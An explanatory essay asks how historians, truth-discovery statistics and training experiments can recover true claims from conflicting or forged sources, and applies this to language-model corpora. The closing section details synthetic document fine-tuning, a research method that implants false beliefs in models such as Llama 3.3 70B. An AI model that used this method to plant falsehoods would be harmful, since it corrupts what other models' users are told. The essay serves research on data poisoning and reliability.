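Bloch gives a modern version with statistics. Three researchers reconstruct the history of prices in one region from different account books, and their curves roughly match. Each set of books contains mistakes, but clerks who worked separately are unlikely to have all erred in the same direction, so the match is good evidence that the curves are about right. If the sources shared a fault, they could agree and still be wrong, as three weighings would on scales with the same fault.

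In circular reporting, a claim seems to be confirmed by a second source that actually got it from the first. Marbot's story of the Danube appears in the works of two contemporaries, General Pelet and the Count of Ségur. Ségur had read Pelet and mostly copied him. Pelet wrote before Marbot's memoirs, but the two men were friends, and Bloch has no doubt that Pelet had often heard Marbot tell the story. Pelet's account therefore doesn't independently confirm Marbot's, even though it is earlier.

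The internet has made such loops faster. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to add a nickname he had made up, the "Brazilian aardvark". Newspapers repeated the name, and the Wikipedia article later cited a newspaper as the source for it. To break a loop like this, someone has to find the earliest document that contains the claim and ask how its author knew. Classical collections of Islamic tradition make that possible by listing, in order, the people who passed on each report, but few web pages do anything comparable.

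### What a model in training has of each step

A model can't apply the physical tests that exposed the Hitler Diaries, because a sequence of tokens has no paper or binding. Nothing physical distinguishes a sentence written in 2026 from one written in 1996. Most corpora also lack the web addresses that would give a clue to a text's origin. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann (2026), historians who work with language models, argue in *HistoRAG* that fine-tuning stores knowledge in the weights, so nobody can trace an answer to its evidence. They prefer systems that search an archive and keep the link to each document.

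Developers have one good substitute for the age of paper, which is the date a web archive captured a page. A page captured in 2014 must have existed by then, just as an eleventh-century manuscript can't contain a thirteenth-century poem. No chatbot wrote it, and it can't be an invention of a later propaganda campaign. But the capture date gives only the latest possible date of composition, and the page may still be false. The date also doesn't help the model unless the developer uses it to select documents or includes it in the text.

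A model is much better equipped to judge whether a text fits its period. It has read more charters, press releases and recipes than any historian could. The traces of period in ordinary writing are strong. When Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann searched 102,189 articles from the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, which covered the years 1950 to 1979, a search that used the terminology of the 1970s returned no passages at all from the 1950s. (That is also a warning, because a search in today's vocabulary may miss the older documents that contradict a claim.)

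But training uses this knowledge in almost the opposite way from a historian. Suppose a model has learned the style of Roman decrees and is then trained on the Donation of Constantine. It might give the word "satraps" a probability of 0.01%, which makes the loss on that word very high, about 9.2. Valla treated the same surprise as a reason to reject the document, whereas training adjusts the weights to make the word less surprising next time. The model may learn that this decree is unusual, and it will certainly be trained on later texts that call it a forgery, but nothing in the loss rewards treating an anomaly as grounds for doubt.

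A corpus contains some of the information used in internal criticism. An article may reveal its author's job and political sympathies, and a model can use these to predict what the author will claim next. A language model that writes about an event from its training alone has not observed the event, so under Langlois and Seignobos's rules its synthetic account is at best second-hand and only as reliable as the documents behind it. Historians can sometimes find a human author's sources by looking for borrowed passages, but this is harder with a model because its sources are spread across billions of words and leave few traces in the output.

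The model's advantage in scale should help most with corroboration. Langlois and Seignobos complained that a critical edition of a single medieval romance could take years, and that some works survive in hundreds of copies that all differ. Software can compare billions of documents. But pretraining doesn't compare documents with one another, and it counts each copy of a claim separately. As with the cake recipes, a model that couldn't tell the copies apart would give each claim a probability that matched its frequency. In the example of the duke, with ten extra copies of C, it would give "fourteen" a probability of 12/14, or 86%. It would be following the majority of copies, which textual critics learned not to do.

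Developers can remove some of the copies before training, usually through deduplication, which catches nearly identical documents. It is less suited to finding articles that tell the same story in different words, as Ségur and Pelet did. Some developers also deliberately add rewordings of the same text. A family tree of the documents would be more informative than a count, but someone would have to build it outside the training process.

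Historians can also record a doubtful claim without accepting it. When only one witness reports something, Langlois and Seignobos would have historians write "Thucydides states", without asserting that it is true. They thought that every statement should carry an estimate of its value, and that nobody had the right to remove that estimate later. A model can learn from such estimates where its training text includes them, but elsewhere it receives only the statement.

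### Where the method runs out

A persistent forger can supply the consistency that critics look for. In the nineteenth century, Denis Vrain-Lucas sold the French mathematician Michel Chasles letters in which Pascal appeared to have discovered the law of gravitation before Newton. As Bloch tells it, a British scholar objected that the letters used astronomical measurements made years after Pascal's death. Vrain-Lucas then forged letters in which Galileo passed the observations to Pascal. The critic replied that Galileo complained of tired eyes in one of the letters, dated 1641, but had been completely blind since the end of 1637. Chasles soon had another letter, dated December 1641, according to which Galileo had only just lost his sight.

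Vrain-Lucas answered every objection with a new forgery that agreed with the earlier ones, so the collection became more coherent even as it became less believable. Bloch concludes that one fraud leads to another and that forgeries tend to come in clusters. Chasles's critics won because Vrain-Lucas could not alter the reliable records of Galileo's life. If his letters had made up most of the surviving evidence about Galileo, a careful reader might well have believed in the discovery. Vrain-Lucas had to write each letter by hand, while a language model can generate thousands of mutually consistent documents in an afternoon.

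Genuine documents can contain falsehoods that no test of origin will detect. In 1834 the French minister Adolphe Thiers, preparing for a trial of secret societies, wrote to a regional prefect that the evidence needed to show "a vast plot" across France. The resulting files were official and authentic, even though Thiers had specified in advance what they should show. Medieval kings signed charters as given on a certain day at a certain place, when their travel accounts show that they were miles away. Many lords declared that they were freeing their serfs out of pure charity, but historians have found the bills charging the serfs for their freedom.

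Too much suspicion causes errors as well. The French Jesuit Jean Hardouin concluded that medieval monks had written the works of Virgil and Horace. A document that fits nothing else may be genuine new evidence. When Bloch was writing, the oldest known charter in French dated from 1204, and he asked what scholars should do if someone found one dated 1180. It might be a fake, or scholars might have been wrong about when scribes began to write charters in French. If historians rejected every anomaly, they would keep their existing beliefs even when those were mistaken.

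Historians have never agreed on a fixed set of rules for deciding which documents to trust. In 1970 the American historian David Hackett Fischer observed that his colleagues did not share or widely follow any specific standards of proof. A popular seven-step list, which textbooks attribute to the German scholar Ernst Bernheim and to Langlois and Seignobos, includes the rules that an event is proved if all the sources agree, and that a whole source can be trusted if outside evidence confirms parts of it. Langlois and Seignobos argue against both ideas at length in their manual, so the list is at best a poor guide to what they thought.

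The number of witnesses cannot decide every question either. Langlois and Seignobos remark that thousands of people have testified to seeing the devil, while no eyewitness account survives of Pisistratus, who ruled Athens in the sixth century BC. Historians accept that Pisistratus existed and reject the devil because the devil conflicts with established science. One could object that the witnesses were not independent, since they had all grown up expecting to see devils. Bloch describes a similar effect of expectation on a sixteenth-century surgeon, normally a careful observer, who saw weapons in the tail of a comet. Either way, historians reject the testimony using knowledge they did not get from the witnesses. A model's knowledge of physics and psychology comes from the same corpus as the testimony, though from different documents.

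## When can the truth be recovered if most sources are false?

Statistics has exact versions of several rules that historians apply by judgement, such as giving more weight to better witnesses and not counting copies as separate evidence. It also has results for cases where most of the evidence is false and nobody knows which part. In these results, the number of false sources often matters less than whether they agree with one another and whether anyone has a few correct answers from elsewhere.

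### Weighing sources of known reliability

The reliability r of a source is the probability that its statement on a given kind of question is true. Take a yes-or-no question, and suppose that the source is equally reliable whichever answer is correct. If the true answer is yes, the source gives a yes with probability r. If the true answer is no, it gives a mistaken yes with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule, a yes from this source multiplies the odds of yes by r/(1 − r), and a no divides them by the same number. (The odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no.) When the sources are independent, their factors multiply, and logarithms turn the product into a sum:

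log-odds of yes = starting log-odds + sum of log(r/(1 − r)) over the yeses − sum of log(r/(1 − r)) over the noes

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other way of combining the answers makes fewer mistakes, as Berend and Kontorovich (2013) recount in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*. The proof assumes that the sources are independent, their reliabilities are known, and the two answers start out equally likely.

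Suppose one source that is 95% reliable gives a yes, while several sources that are each 60% reliable give a no. Starting from even odds, the yes multiplies the odds of yes by 19, and each independent no divides them by 1.5.

| Answers | Odds of yes | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|
| One 95% yes, five independent 60% noes | 19 / 1.5⁵ = 2.5 | 71% |
| One 95% yes, ten independent 60% noes | 19 / 1.5¹⁰ = 0.33 | 25% |
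| One 95% yes, ten 60% noes copied from one source | 19 / 1.5 = 12.7 | 93% |

Most sources answer no in every case, so a majority vote would always return no. In the last case, nine of the ten noes add no evidence, because the copyists would have repeated the original answer whether it was right or wrong.

How likely the claim was to begin with also matters. If a claim has a 1% chance of being true before any source is consulted, confirmation from the source that is right 95% of the time raises that chance to only 16%.

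Berend and Kontorovich also work out how fast the risk of error falls as more sources are added. The rate depends on the sum of (r − ½) × log(r/(1 − r)) over all the sources. A 95% source contributes 1.32 to this sum and a 60% source contributes 0.04, so one good source reduces the risk about as much as 33 mediocre ones. The table might suggest a smaller number, since the good source's yes outweighs only seven opposing noes from mediocre sources, but 33 mediocre sources will rarely all agree, and most of their votes cancel.

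A source that is usually wrong is informative too. A source with 10% reliability has a weight, log(r/(1 − r)), of −2.2, so a "yes" from it supports "no" as strongly as a "no" from a source with 90% reliability. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) describes a negative weight as equivalent to reversing the vote. Only a source that is right exactly half the time adds nothing. Reversing a source's claims is risky in practice, though, because a dishonest source isn't wrong about everything. The clone of The New Voice of Ukraine carried mostly genuine articles, and a reader who reversed every claim on it would have done much worse than one who believed them all.

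Many questions have more than two possible answers, so the correct answer can get the most votes even if nearly every source is wrong. Suppose a question has one correct answer and 99 wrong ones, and each of 100 sources is right only 10% of the time. If the mistakes are spread evenly, about ten sources give the correct answer and each wrong answer gets about one vote. In general, if there are n equally likely wrong answers and each source is right with probability r, a vote multiplies the odds of its answer against any particular rival by nr/(1 − r), which is 11 in this example. But if the 90 mistaken sources all give the same wrong answer, it gets 90 votes and the correct answer gets ten. Scattered errors, such as invented citations that rarely repeat from one paper to the next, are therefore much less dangerous than the same number of errors that agree with each other.

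### Estimating truth and reliability together

Usually someone has to estimate the sources' reliabilities first. They can do this by counting how often each source was right on a set of checked answers, but the estimates are unreliable when there are few checks. A source that was right in all three of its checks has an estimated reliability of 100%, which gives it infinite weight. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich suggest using the estimate minus one half as the weight. This is safer, but it can't make full use of a single excellent source.

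Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the right answers when none have been checked, in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They worked on medical records, which can contain errors even when nobody knows the patient's true response. Their procedure starts with provisional answers, scores each observer against them, recomputes the answers with more weight on the observers who scored higher, and repeats until the results settle. Computer scientists later used the same procedure to resolve conflicts between websites and called it "truth discovery".

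*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Three sources list the employers of five database researchers. In the first step, every source has an equal vote.

| Researcher | Source A | Source B | Source C | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Microsoft Research |
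| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | Three-way tie |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Univ. of Washington | Google |
| Agreement with the settled answers | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | |

In the second step, the scores become weights. Source A has the best record, so its answer breaks the tie, correctly giving UC Irvine as Carey's employer. Scored against all five answers, B now gets 60% and C gets 40%, and another round changes nothing. To avoid an infinite weight for A, Dong and colleagues set its reliability to 97%. With five possible wrong answers, the probability of UC Irvine is then about 92%.

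The loop can do much better than a vote. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) constructs a case in which most workers on a labelling site are spammers. As more workers are added, voting keeps making errors, while the error of Dawid and Skene's method shrinks exponentially. If the spammers answer yes-or-no questions at random, for instance, they agree with everyone about half the time. The competent workers agree with one another more often, so the loop can identify them. In the same analysis, voting was more robust when the model's assumptions were wrong. The main assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that the responses are independent once the true answer is fixed.

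### Why agreement alone cannot settle the matter

Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, recover reliabilities directly from how often sources agree. For two independent sources, take the share of yes-or-no questions on which they agree and subtract the share on which they disagree. The result equals (2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1). Suppose that A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The three differences are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and therefore

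(2r_A − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64.

So 2r_A − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8, and A is right either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. In the first case B and C have reliabilities of 80% and 70%, and in the second, 20% and 30%. Both sets of reliabilities produce the same pattern of agreement, because two sources that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question also agree. Swapping every true answer for its opposite and every reliability r for 1 − r would leave the data unchanged, so collecting more of it would not help.

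Bonald and Combes prove that the reliabilities can be determined if at least three sources are informative and the average reliability is above 50%. This condition can hold even when most sources are wrong more often than right. For example, three sources at 95% and twenty at 45% average 51.5%, so the method would eventually find the right answers. It would need a great many questions, because the number required to tell the right answers from their opposites grows rapidly as the average approaches 50%. If ten sources are at 90% and fifteen at 10%, the average is 42%, and a method that assumes an average above 50% would return the opposite of every true answer, with more confidence as the data grew.

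Programs for truth discovery need some assumption of this kind. In *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) assume that sources seldom assert falsehoods, because without that assumption their model "could flip every truth while still achieving high likelihood". They don't assume that omissions are rare, since even good sources often leave things out. In their example, one film database lists only one of a film's three stars, while another lists two of them and an actor who wasn't in the film. Counting omissions as well as listings, both are right about two of the four names, but only the first deserves belief when it adds a name that no other source has.

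*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) contains a similar tie. In one of its examples, three sources give birthplaces for six politicians. The survey presents truth discovery as finding all six correct answers, including Hawaii for Barack Obama, although two of the three sources give Kenya. Source 2 is right about all six. Sources 2 and 3 agree with each other on Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 on Washington and with Source 3 on Obama, and all three differ on Gandhi. The pattern stays the same if Sources 2 and 3 are exchanged, so a program that considers only which sources agree has no basis for choosing Hawaii. Either Washington's or Obama's birthplace from a reliable register would break the tie.

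Most programs that weigh sources start by giving each one the same weight, and Li and colleagues warn that the results may then depend on the majority. They cite a task in which 18 programs extracted facts from text, and 62% of the correct answers were each found by only one or two programs. In the studies they review, even a small set of answers known to be true improved results.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

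The table of employers has two more sources. D repeats all five of C's entries, and E repeats four but changes Stonebraker's employer to Microsoft. When five sources vote instead of three, the wrong employer wins for DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. The loop then makes the problem worse by scoring the sources against these results. It counts C and D as right five times out of five and E four times, but A, the only source with no errors, only twice.

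Dong and colleagues turn the textual critics' rule about shared mistakes into a calculation. Let n be the number of possible wrong answers and c the probability that a copier copies any given entry. Two independent sources give the same wrong answer with probability

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / n.

If the second source copies from the first, the probability is

c(1 − r₁) + (1 − c)(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) / n.

With reliabilities of 40%, five possible wrong answers and c = 0.8, C and D have a 7% chance of making the same mistake on a question if they are independent and a 49% chance if one copies the other. Each shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about seven, while each shared correct answer only about doubles them. C and D share three mistakes and two correct answers, which together multiply the odds by nearly 1,600. A and B agree on three of the five researchers but share no mistakes,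 and Dong and colleagues calculate that they are about 92% likely to be independent.

If D is almost certainly a copier and c is 0.8, the program gives D's vote about a fifth of its normal weight. It still counts the vote because D may have found some entries independently. The program also has to check for copying from the first round. If it waits until after a vote, it may already have accepted the copied errors as correct, and C and D will then seem to share only correct answers.

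*Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), which first set out the method, tested it on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookstores. The listings often disagreed about who wrote a book, so the researchers checked each method's answers against the covers of 100 books. Voting gave the correct list of authors for 71% of them. Weighting the stores by estimated accuracy raised this to 79%, detecting copies to 83%, and doing both to 87%. The stores that others copied most were not especially accurate, and a vote among only the top ten was right 58% of the time. However, the stores had no reason to try to fool the algorithm, so the experiment tested the method on careless errors rather than deliberate fabrication.

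A shared mistake is much stronger evidence of copying when there are many ways to be wrong. If two sources each have a reliability of 60% and c = 0.8, a shared mistake is about 200 times as likely if one copied the other than if they were independent, given 100 possible wrong answers. For a yes-or-no question, it is only 2.2 times as likely. A made-up name or an exact false figure that appears on two websites is therefore good evidence of copying, while a shared wrong opinion is weak evidence. Li and colleagues note that the method also fails when sources copy from a good source, since they then share few mistakes.

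People can also make the same mistake without copying one another. *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) mentions a survey in which more than 60% of respondents endorsed the false claim that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Presumably they answered independently and got it wrong because they had heard of Philadelphia more often than Harrisburg.

### When the false majority can be anything

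The loop and the copy detector both assume that false sources follow simple rules, such as making mistakes at a steady rate. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) drops that assumption. A fraction α of the data is genuine, drawn independently from the distribution of interest. The rest can be anything, and an adversary may even choose it after seeing the genuine part.

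If α is one half or less, nobody can guarantee a single correct answer. At exactly one half, the adversary can make a shifted copy of the genuine data, and nothing in the data shows which half is real. The paper therefore defines two weaker goals.

In list-decodable learning, an algorithm must output at most m candidate answers, at least one of which is within a chosen error of the truth. In semi-verified learning, the algorithm also receives k data points known to come from the genuine distribution, and it must give a single answer.

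To see why a short list is possible, imagine 1,000 documents that each give a ship's position on a certain day. Two hundred are genuine and lie close to the true position, and a forger wrote the other 800. If the forger scatters the false positions across the ocean, the only large cluster is the genuine one. If the forged documents agree on a false position, they form their own cluster. Anyone who knows that 200 documents are genuine can ignore smaller clusters, and the forger has only enough documents for four clusters of 200. A list of five positions, or 1/α, will therefore include the true one. If the forger puts all 800 documents in one place, the list has two positions, and four times as many documents support the false one. Forgeries placed very near the genuine positions can't move the answer far.

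Consistent forgeries are therefore easy to separate from the genuine documents, but they are also a credible alternative to them, and the method can't determine which cluster is real.

For data in many dimensions, Charikar and colleagues prove that when a fraction α of the data is genuine, an efficient algorithm can produce a list of roughly 1/α candidate means. If the genuine data has a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the best candidate is within a constant times σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. At α = 10%, this bound is a constant times 5.5σ, which would be a large error if each data point were a single number. With 10,000 measurements per data point, each with a standard deviation of σ, a typical genuine point is about 100σ from the mean, so the list narrows down the mean's location considerably. When α is at least 51%, one candidate is enough.

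### Choosing from the list

Charikar and colleagues expect that about log(m) verified points will identify the right candidate among m. The number is logarithmic because each point can eliminate a large share of the remaining candidates. Suppose a wrong candidate has a 50% chance of fitting any one verified point. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that any wrong one fits 20 points is about 0.1%. With a million candidates, 30 points reduce the chance to about the same level. A person who can verify a few dozen facts may therefore be able to use a very large untrusted collection.

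Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, show how small the genuine fraction can become. In their setting there are n yes-or-no items, and each reviewer judges a random set of r of them (r is a number of items here, not a reliability). A fraction α of the reviewers are good and judge each item wrongly with probability p, while the others can answer in any way they like. A number of verified answers that doesn't grow with n is enough to recover almost all the true values, provided that

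α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If each reviewer judges ten items and good reviewers never make mistakes, slightly more than one good reviewer in 1,024 is enough to recover the truth. If good reviewers misjudge 10% of items, the requirement rises to about one in 357.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when each reviewer rates two items, good reviewers make no errors and α = 30%. There are four possible pairs of answers for items x and y. The true pair gets at least 30% of the reviews of those items. At least one pair must get 25% or less, so the algorithm can rule it out without excluding the true one. If it rules out "x true, y false", then y must be true whenever x is. Every pair of items gives at least one constraint like this, so for each item, one of its two values would settle at least half of the other items.

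The algorithm guesses that every item has the less informative of its two possible values, then checks a random sample of these guesses against verified answers. If the whole sample matches, the guesses are correct for nearly every item. If a guess is wrong, that item has the more informative value, which determines the values of half the other items, and the algorithm repeats the process on those still undetermined.

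The condition on α can't be relaxed. When α is exactly 1/(2 − 2p)^r, the bad reviewers can make every possible pattern of answers equally common, so the data contains no information.

The method needs an enormous number of reviewers, though. The number is on the order of n^r, which is 10³⁰ for 1,000 items and ten judgements per reviewer. The number of verified answers needed doesn't depend on n, but it can still be very large. With ten judgements per reviewer and a 1% error in the final answers, the formula for the fast algorithm gives something like 100 million. A second argument in the paper reduces this to thousands, but the algorithm it suggests is far too slow to run. The result is more useful as evidence about what untrusted data can contain than as a practical procedure.

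Zeng and Shen instead use verified answers to remove bad workers. Suppose that 80% of the workers on a labelling site are malicious and the other 20% are always right. A false answer can't get more than 80% of the votes, so any answer with more support than that must be correct. When no answer gets that much, the algorithm can ask a trusted expert and remove the workers who were wrong. Malicious workers therefore have to answer correctly or be removed. The expert only needs to answer a constant number of questions. The method also works if the honest workers make occasional mistakes, but when 80% of workers are malicious, the honest ones have to be wrong less than 1.25% of the time. A common misconception like the one about Philadelphia would break that condition.

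### The cost of greater accuracy

Until recently, longer lists did little to improve accuracy. In the standard test case, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, the best candidate could still be off by about √log(1/α) standard deviations, and that error grows as the genuine fraction shrinks. In November 2025 Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025) proved in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* that any error ε is achievable with a list of

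exp(O(log²(1/α) / ε²))

candidates. The length does not depend on the number of dimensions, and the team proved that no method can do substantially better.

These lists are short only when the required accuracy is modest. If the unspecified constant were 1 and a quarter of the data were genuine, an error of half a standard deviation would need about 2,200 candidates, and an error of a tenth of a standard deviation would need around 10⁸³. But the number of trusted points needed depends on the logarithm of the list's length, divided by ε². Under the same assumptions, an error of a tenth takes about 19,000 trusted points, while estimating the mean of 10,000-dimensional data to the same accuracy from trusted points alone would take about a million. The untrusted data, three-quarters of it arbitrary, could therefore in principle replace most of the trusted data, but the running time grows so steeply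 with accuracy that nobody could carry out this calculation.

### What a trusted set has to be like

These results give a strong reason to use a trusted set, a small body of data known to be genuine. A trusted set can resolve ambiguities that would remain however much untrusted data was added, and it can be tiny compared with the untrusted collection. A single verified answer can be enough to resolve the ambiguity between the mirror-image reliabilities.

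The trusted set has to be independent of the people who made the forgeries. The handwriting samples used to check the Hitler Diaries were not. The set also has to cover the disputed questions. Suppose a false candidate agrees with the truth on 999 questions out of 1,000, much as a cloned news site matches the original except for one planted article. A checker would need about 700 randomly chosen verified answers to have an even chance of noticing the difference, but could notice it with one verified answer to a question on which the candidates disagree. The logarithmic rule assumes that wrong candidates are wrong often enough for random checks to catch them.

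### Why the guarantees do not transfer to language models

The theorems allow the false data to be arbitrary, but they require the genuine data to be independent draws from one distribution. Accurate web pages quote, paraphrase and copy one another, so a thousand of them may contain only as much information as a few independent pages. The genuine fraction also varies by subject. A corpus could be 90% accurate overall but contain nothing accurate about an obscure village that only propagandists have described. In that case, even a long list of candidates might not include the truth.

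A data point is "genuine" in these theorems if it comes from the distribution that someone wants to learn about, which is a narrower meaning than the word has for documents. If a developer's trusted set consisted of text known to be written by people, the developer could at most use these results to learn what human writing is like, including the mistakes people often make. To learn which claims are true, the developer would need a trusted set of verified claims.

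Truth discovery algorithms also need a table that records which source gave which answer to which question, and a corpus doesn't contain one. In most pretraining corpora, the web addresses have been removed, the same claim can appear in many wordings, and nobody has marked which sentences answer the same question. A developer could try to build such a table before training, or use trusted answers to check a model's output before another model trains on it. Either would be a separate step with its own errors.

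Ordinary pretraining contains no such step. It most closely resembles producing the list of candidates, because a model that has read conflicting documents can give some probability to each version of a claim. But those probabilities tend to follow how often each version appears, as in the cake example, and none of these theorems implies that training will correct them.

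## Does ordinary training favour true claims over false ones?

Training could favour true claims indirectly, even though the training loss doesn't measure truth. True claims, unlike most mistakes, tend to follow from a few general rules. A model that has learned to multiply can predict the correct answer to any multiplication, but it would have to memorise each careless mistake separately. Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models on mathematics texts that contradict themselves.

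### A corpus with two answers to every problem

The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and calculus. Every problem appears twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors. In another, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem follow the same false rule, so the errors are consistent with each other. A model that only matched the frequencies in its training data would assign equal probability to the correct and wrong solutions.

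When the false solutions contained random errors, Krestnikov's models with 86 million parameters (weights) gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability. With a second corpus, built differently, the figure was 59.4%. When the false solutions followed a coherent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any of four model sizes, from 3.5 million to 86 million parameters, and its share was between 43.5% and 48.8%. The false solutions were slightly shorter, which makes them more probable, and about half of the shortfall disappeared when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length.

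Models smaller than 86 million parameters showed no preference for the truth on the main corpus, even when the errors were random. This is weak evidence about what they had learned, because very small models give a lot of probability to text that was not in their training data. In a related test, a model with 3.5 million parameters, trained without any false rules, put about a third of the probability on wrong answers. On the second corpus, the preference appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

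### Why the usual test exaggerates

Most studies of contradictory data use a pairwise test, which counts how often a model gives a correct answer more probability than one particular wrong answer. This works badly when there are many ways to be wrong. The problems in Krestnikov's main corpus had 12 possible wrong solutions on average. A model that matched frequencies but couldn't predict which error would appear would give 50% to the correct solution and about 4% to each wrong one. It would win every comparison without preferring the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore adds up all the wrong solutions:

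share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

By this measure, the correct solution has an advantage of 9 percentage points at 86 million parameters. In the pairwise test on the same models, the correct solution wins 87.4% of the time, which looks like an advantage of 37 points.

Krestnikov has withdrawn two experiments as evidence because of this problem. In one, each type of problem had several false rules, which were applied at random. Going from one rule to two raised the pairwise score from 47% to 79%, and in the first version of the paper Krestnikov took this as a sign that training penalises falsehoods that are harder to describe. But the summed share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The other experiment used a single false rule that looked up a number in a table and added it to a product. As the table grew from 1 entry to 64, the correct solution did better against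 the one wrong solution in the corpus, but its share against all possible wrong solutions fell slightly. In the revised paper, Krestnikov no longer claims that the preference for truth grows with the complexity of the falsehood, or that it appears at every model size.

The pairwise test does capture something that matters to users, who normally see a single answer. When errors are scattered, the correct answer can be the most probable one even if the wrong answers together have as much probability, much as it can win a vote among unreliable sources. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and models trained with a coherent false rule solved 35.5%. Even with four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one kept 36% of the probability, where matching frequencies would give it 20%. Coherent errors simply won when they were in the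 majority. If 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. (The pairwise test is fair here, because each problem has only one wrong answer.)

The result for coherent rules has one exception, so coherence doesn't always protect a false rule. When the table in the withdrawn experiment had a single entry, the false rule always added the same number to the first product, which is about as coherent as a false rule can be. The correct solution still got 55.6% of the probability at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. This false rule corrupted only one multiplication and left the rest of the working correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation of why that would matter.

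### Larger models and predictable errors

Krestnikov also trained models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters and tested them on new problems. In a third version of the corpus, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten changes produced the false answer. The errors looked varied, but a model could learn to predict them. The table gives the correct answer's share of the probability.

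| How the corpus chose the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.9% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| From a table of ten, by a visible digit | 44.7% | 43.4% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |

The result seems to depend on whether a model can predict the false answer from the problem. However, the bottom row doesn't show that the models preferred the falsehood. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer still got about 65% when compared with only the wrong answer that the rule selected. The rest of the missing probability had gone to other wrong answers, so the models may just have been less sure of their arithmetic. Krestnikov didn't save the data that would distinguish between these explanations.

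The advantage of true claims over random errors is about the same at 3.08 billion parameters as at 418 million, so there is no sign that size alone makes it a strong filter. But the larger models didn't get proportionally more training, and a model of similar size with an older design showed almost no advantage (51.2%). Llama 3.1 405B, which DFRLab tested for memorised propaganda, is also more than 100 times larger than the largest model here.

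The content of the corpus probably limits the comparison more than the size of the models. Half of the training text about each problem was wrong, and nothing else in the corpus could expose a false rule for factoring. Claims in a web corpus are usually more connected. A false baking temperature, for example, conflicts with accurate recipes and with how sugar behaves in a hot oven. Krestnikov's results are therefore most relevant to claims with few connections to others, such as a minor event in a small town. One test with real text fits this reading. Krestnikov replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs preferred the originals in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

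### How to implant a consistent falsehood

Large models start with a great deal of accurate knowledge, so the practical question is whether consistent false text can override it. Synthetic document fine-tuning tests this directly, using a method that AI safety researchers developed to control what a model believes. Slocum and colleagues begin by writing several paragraphs describing a world in which the false claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. If the claim were that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, for example, the description would have to cover the effect on the length of the year.

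A language model then proposes types of document that might exist in such a world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It suggests specific documents of each type, writes them, and revises each one. The researchers put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and mix 40,000 of them, about 500 tokens each, with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then fine-tune a chat model on the mixture with the same kind of loss as in pretraining. Without the marker and the web pages, the fine-tuned model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

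Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some described plausible events from after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group. Others described false events from before that date. The rest were subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane, or egregious errors, such as the false law of gravity.

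They tested three aspects of what they call belief depth. To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should expect bakery ovens to wear out sooner, which affects its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The fine-tuned models generally used the false claims, though less reliably when the claims were egregious. Models that had only read the claim in their prompt also used it.

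In debates, the prompted models often gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it. Slocum and colleagues also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. The longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F, but it still settled on the implanted 450°F. Once the model had reached a conclusion early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model began to repeat itself, so the result may not hold for newer models that can reason usefully for much longer.

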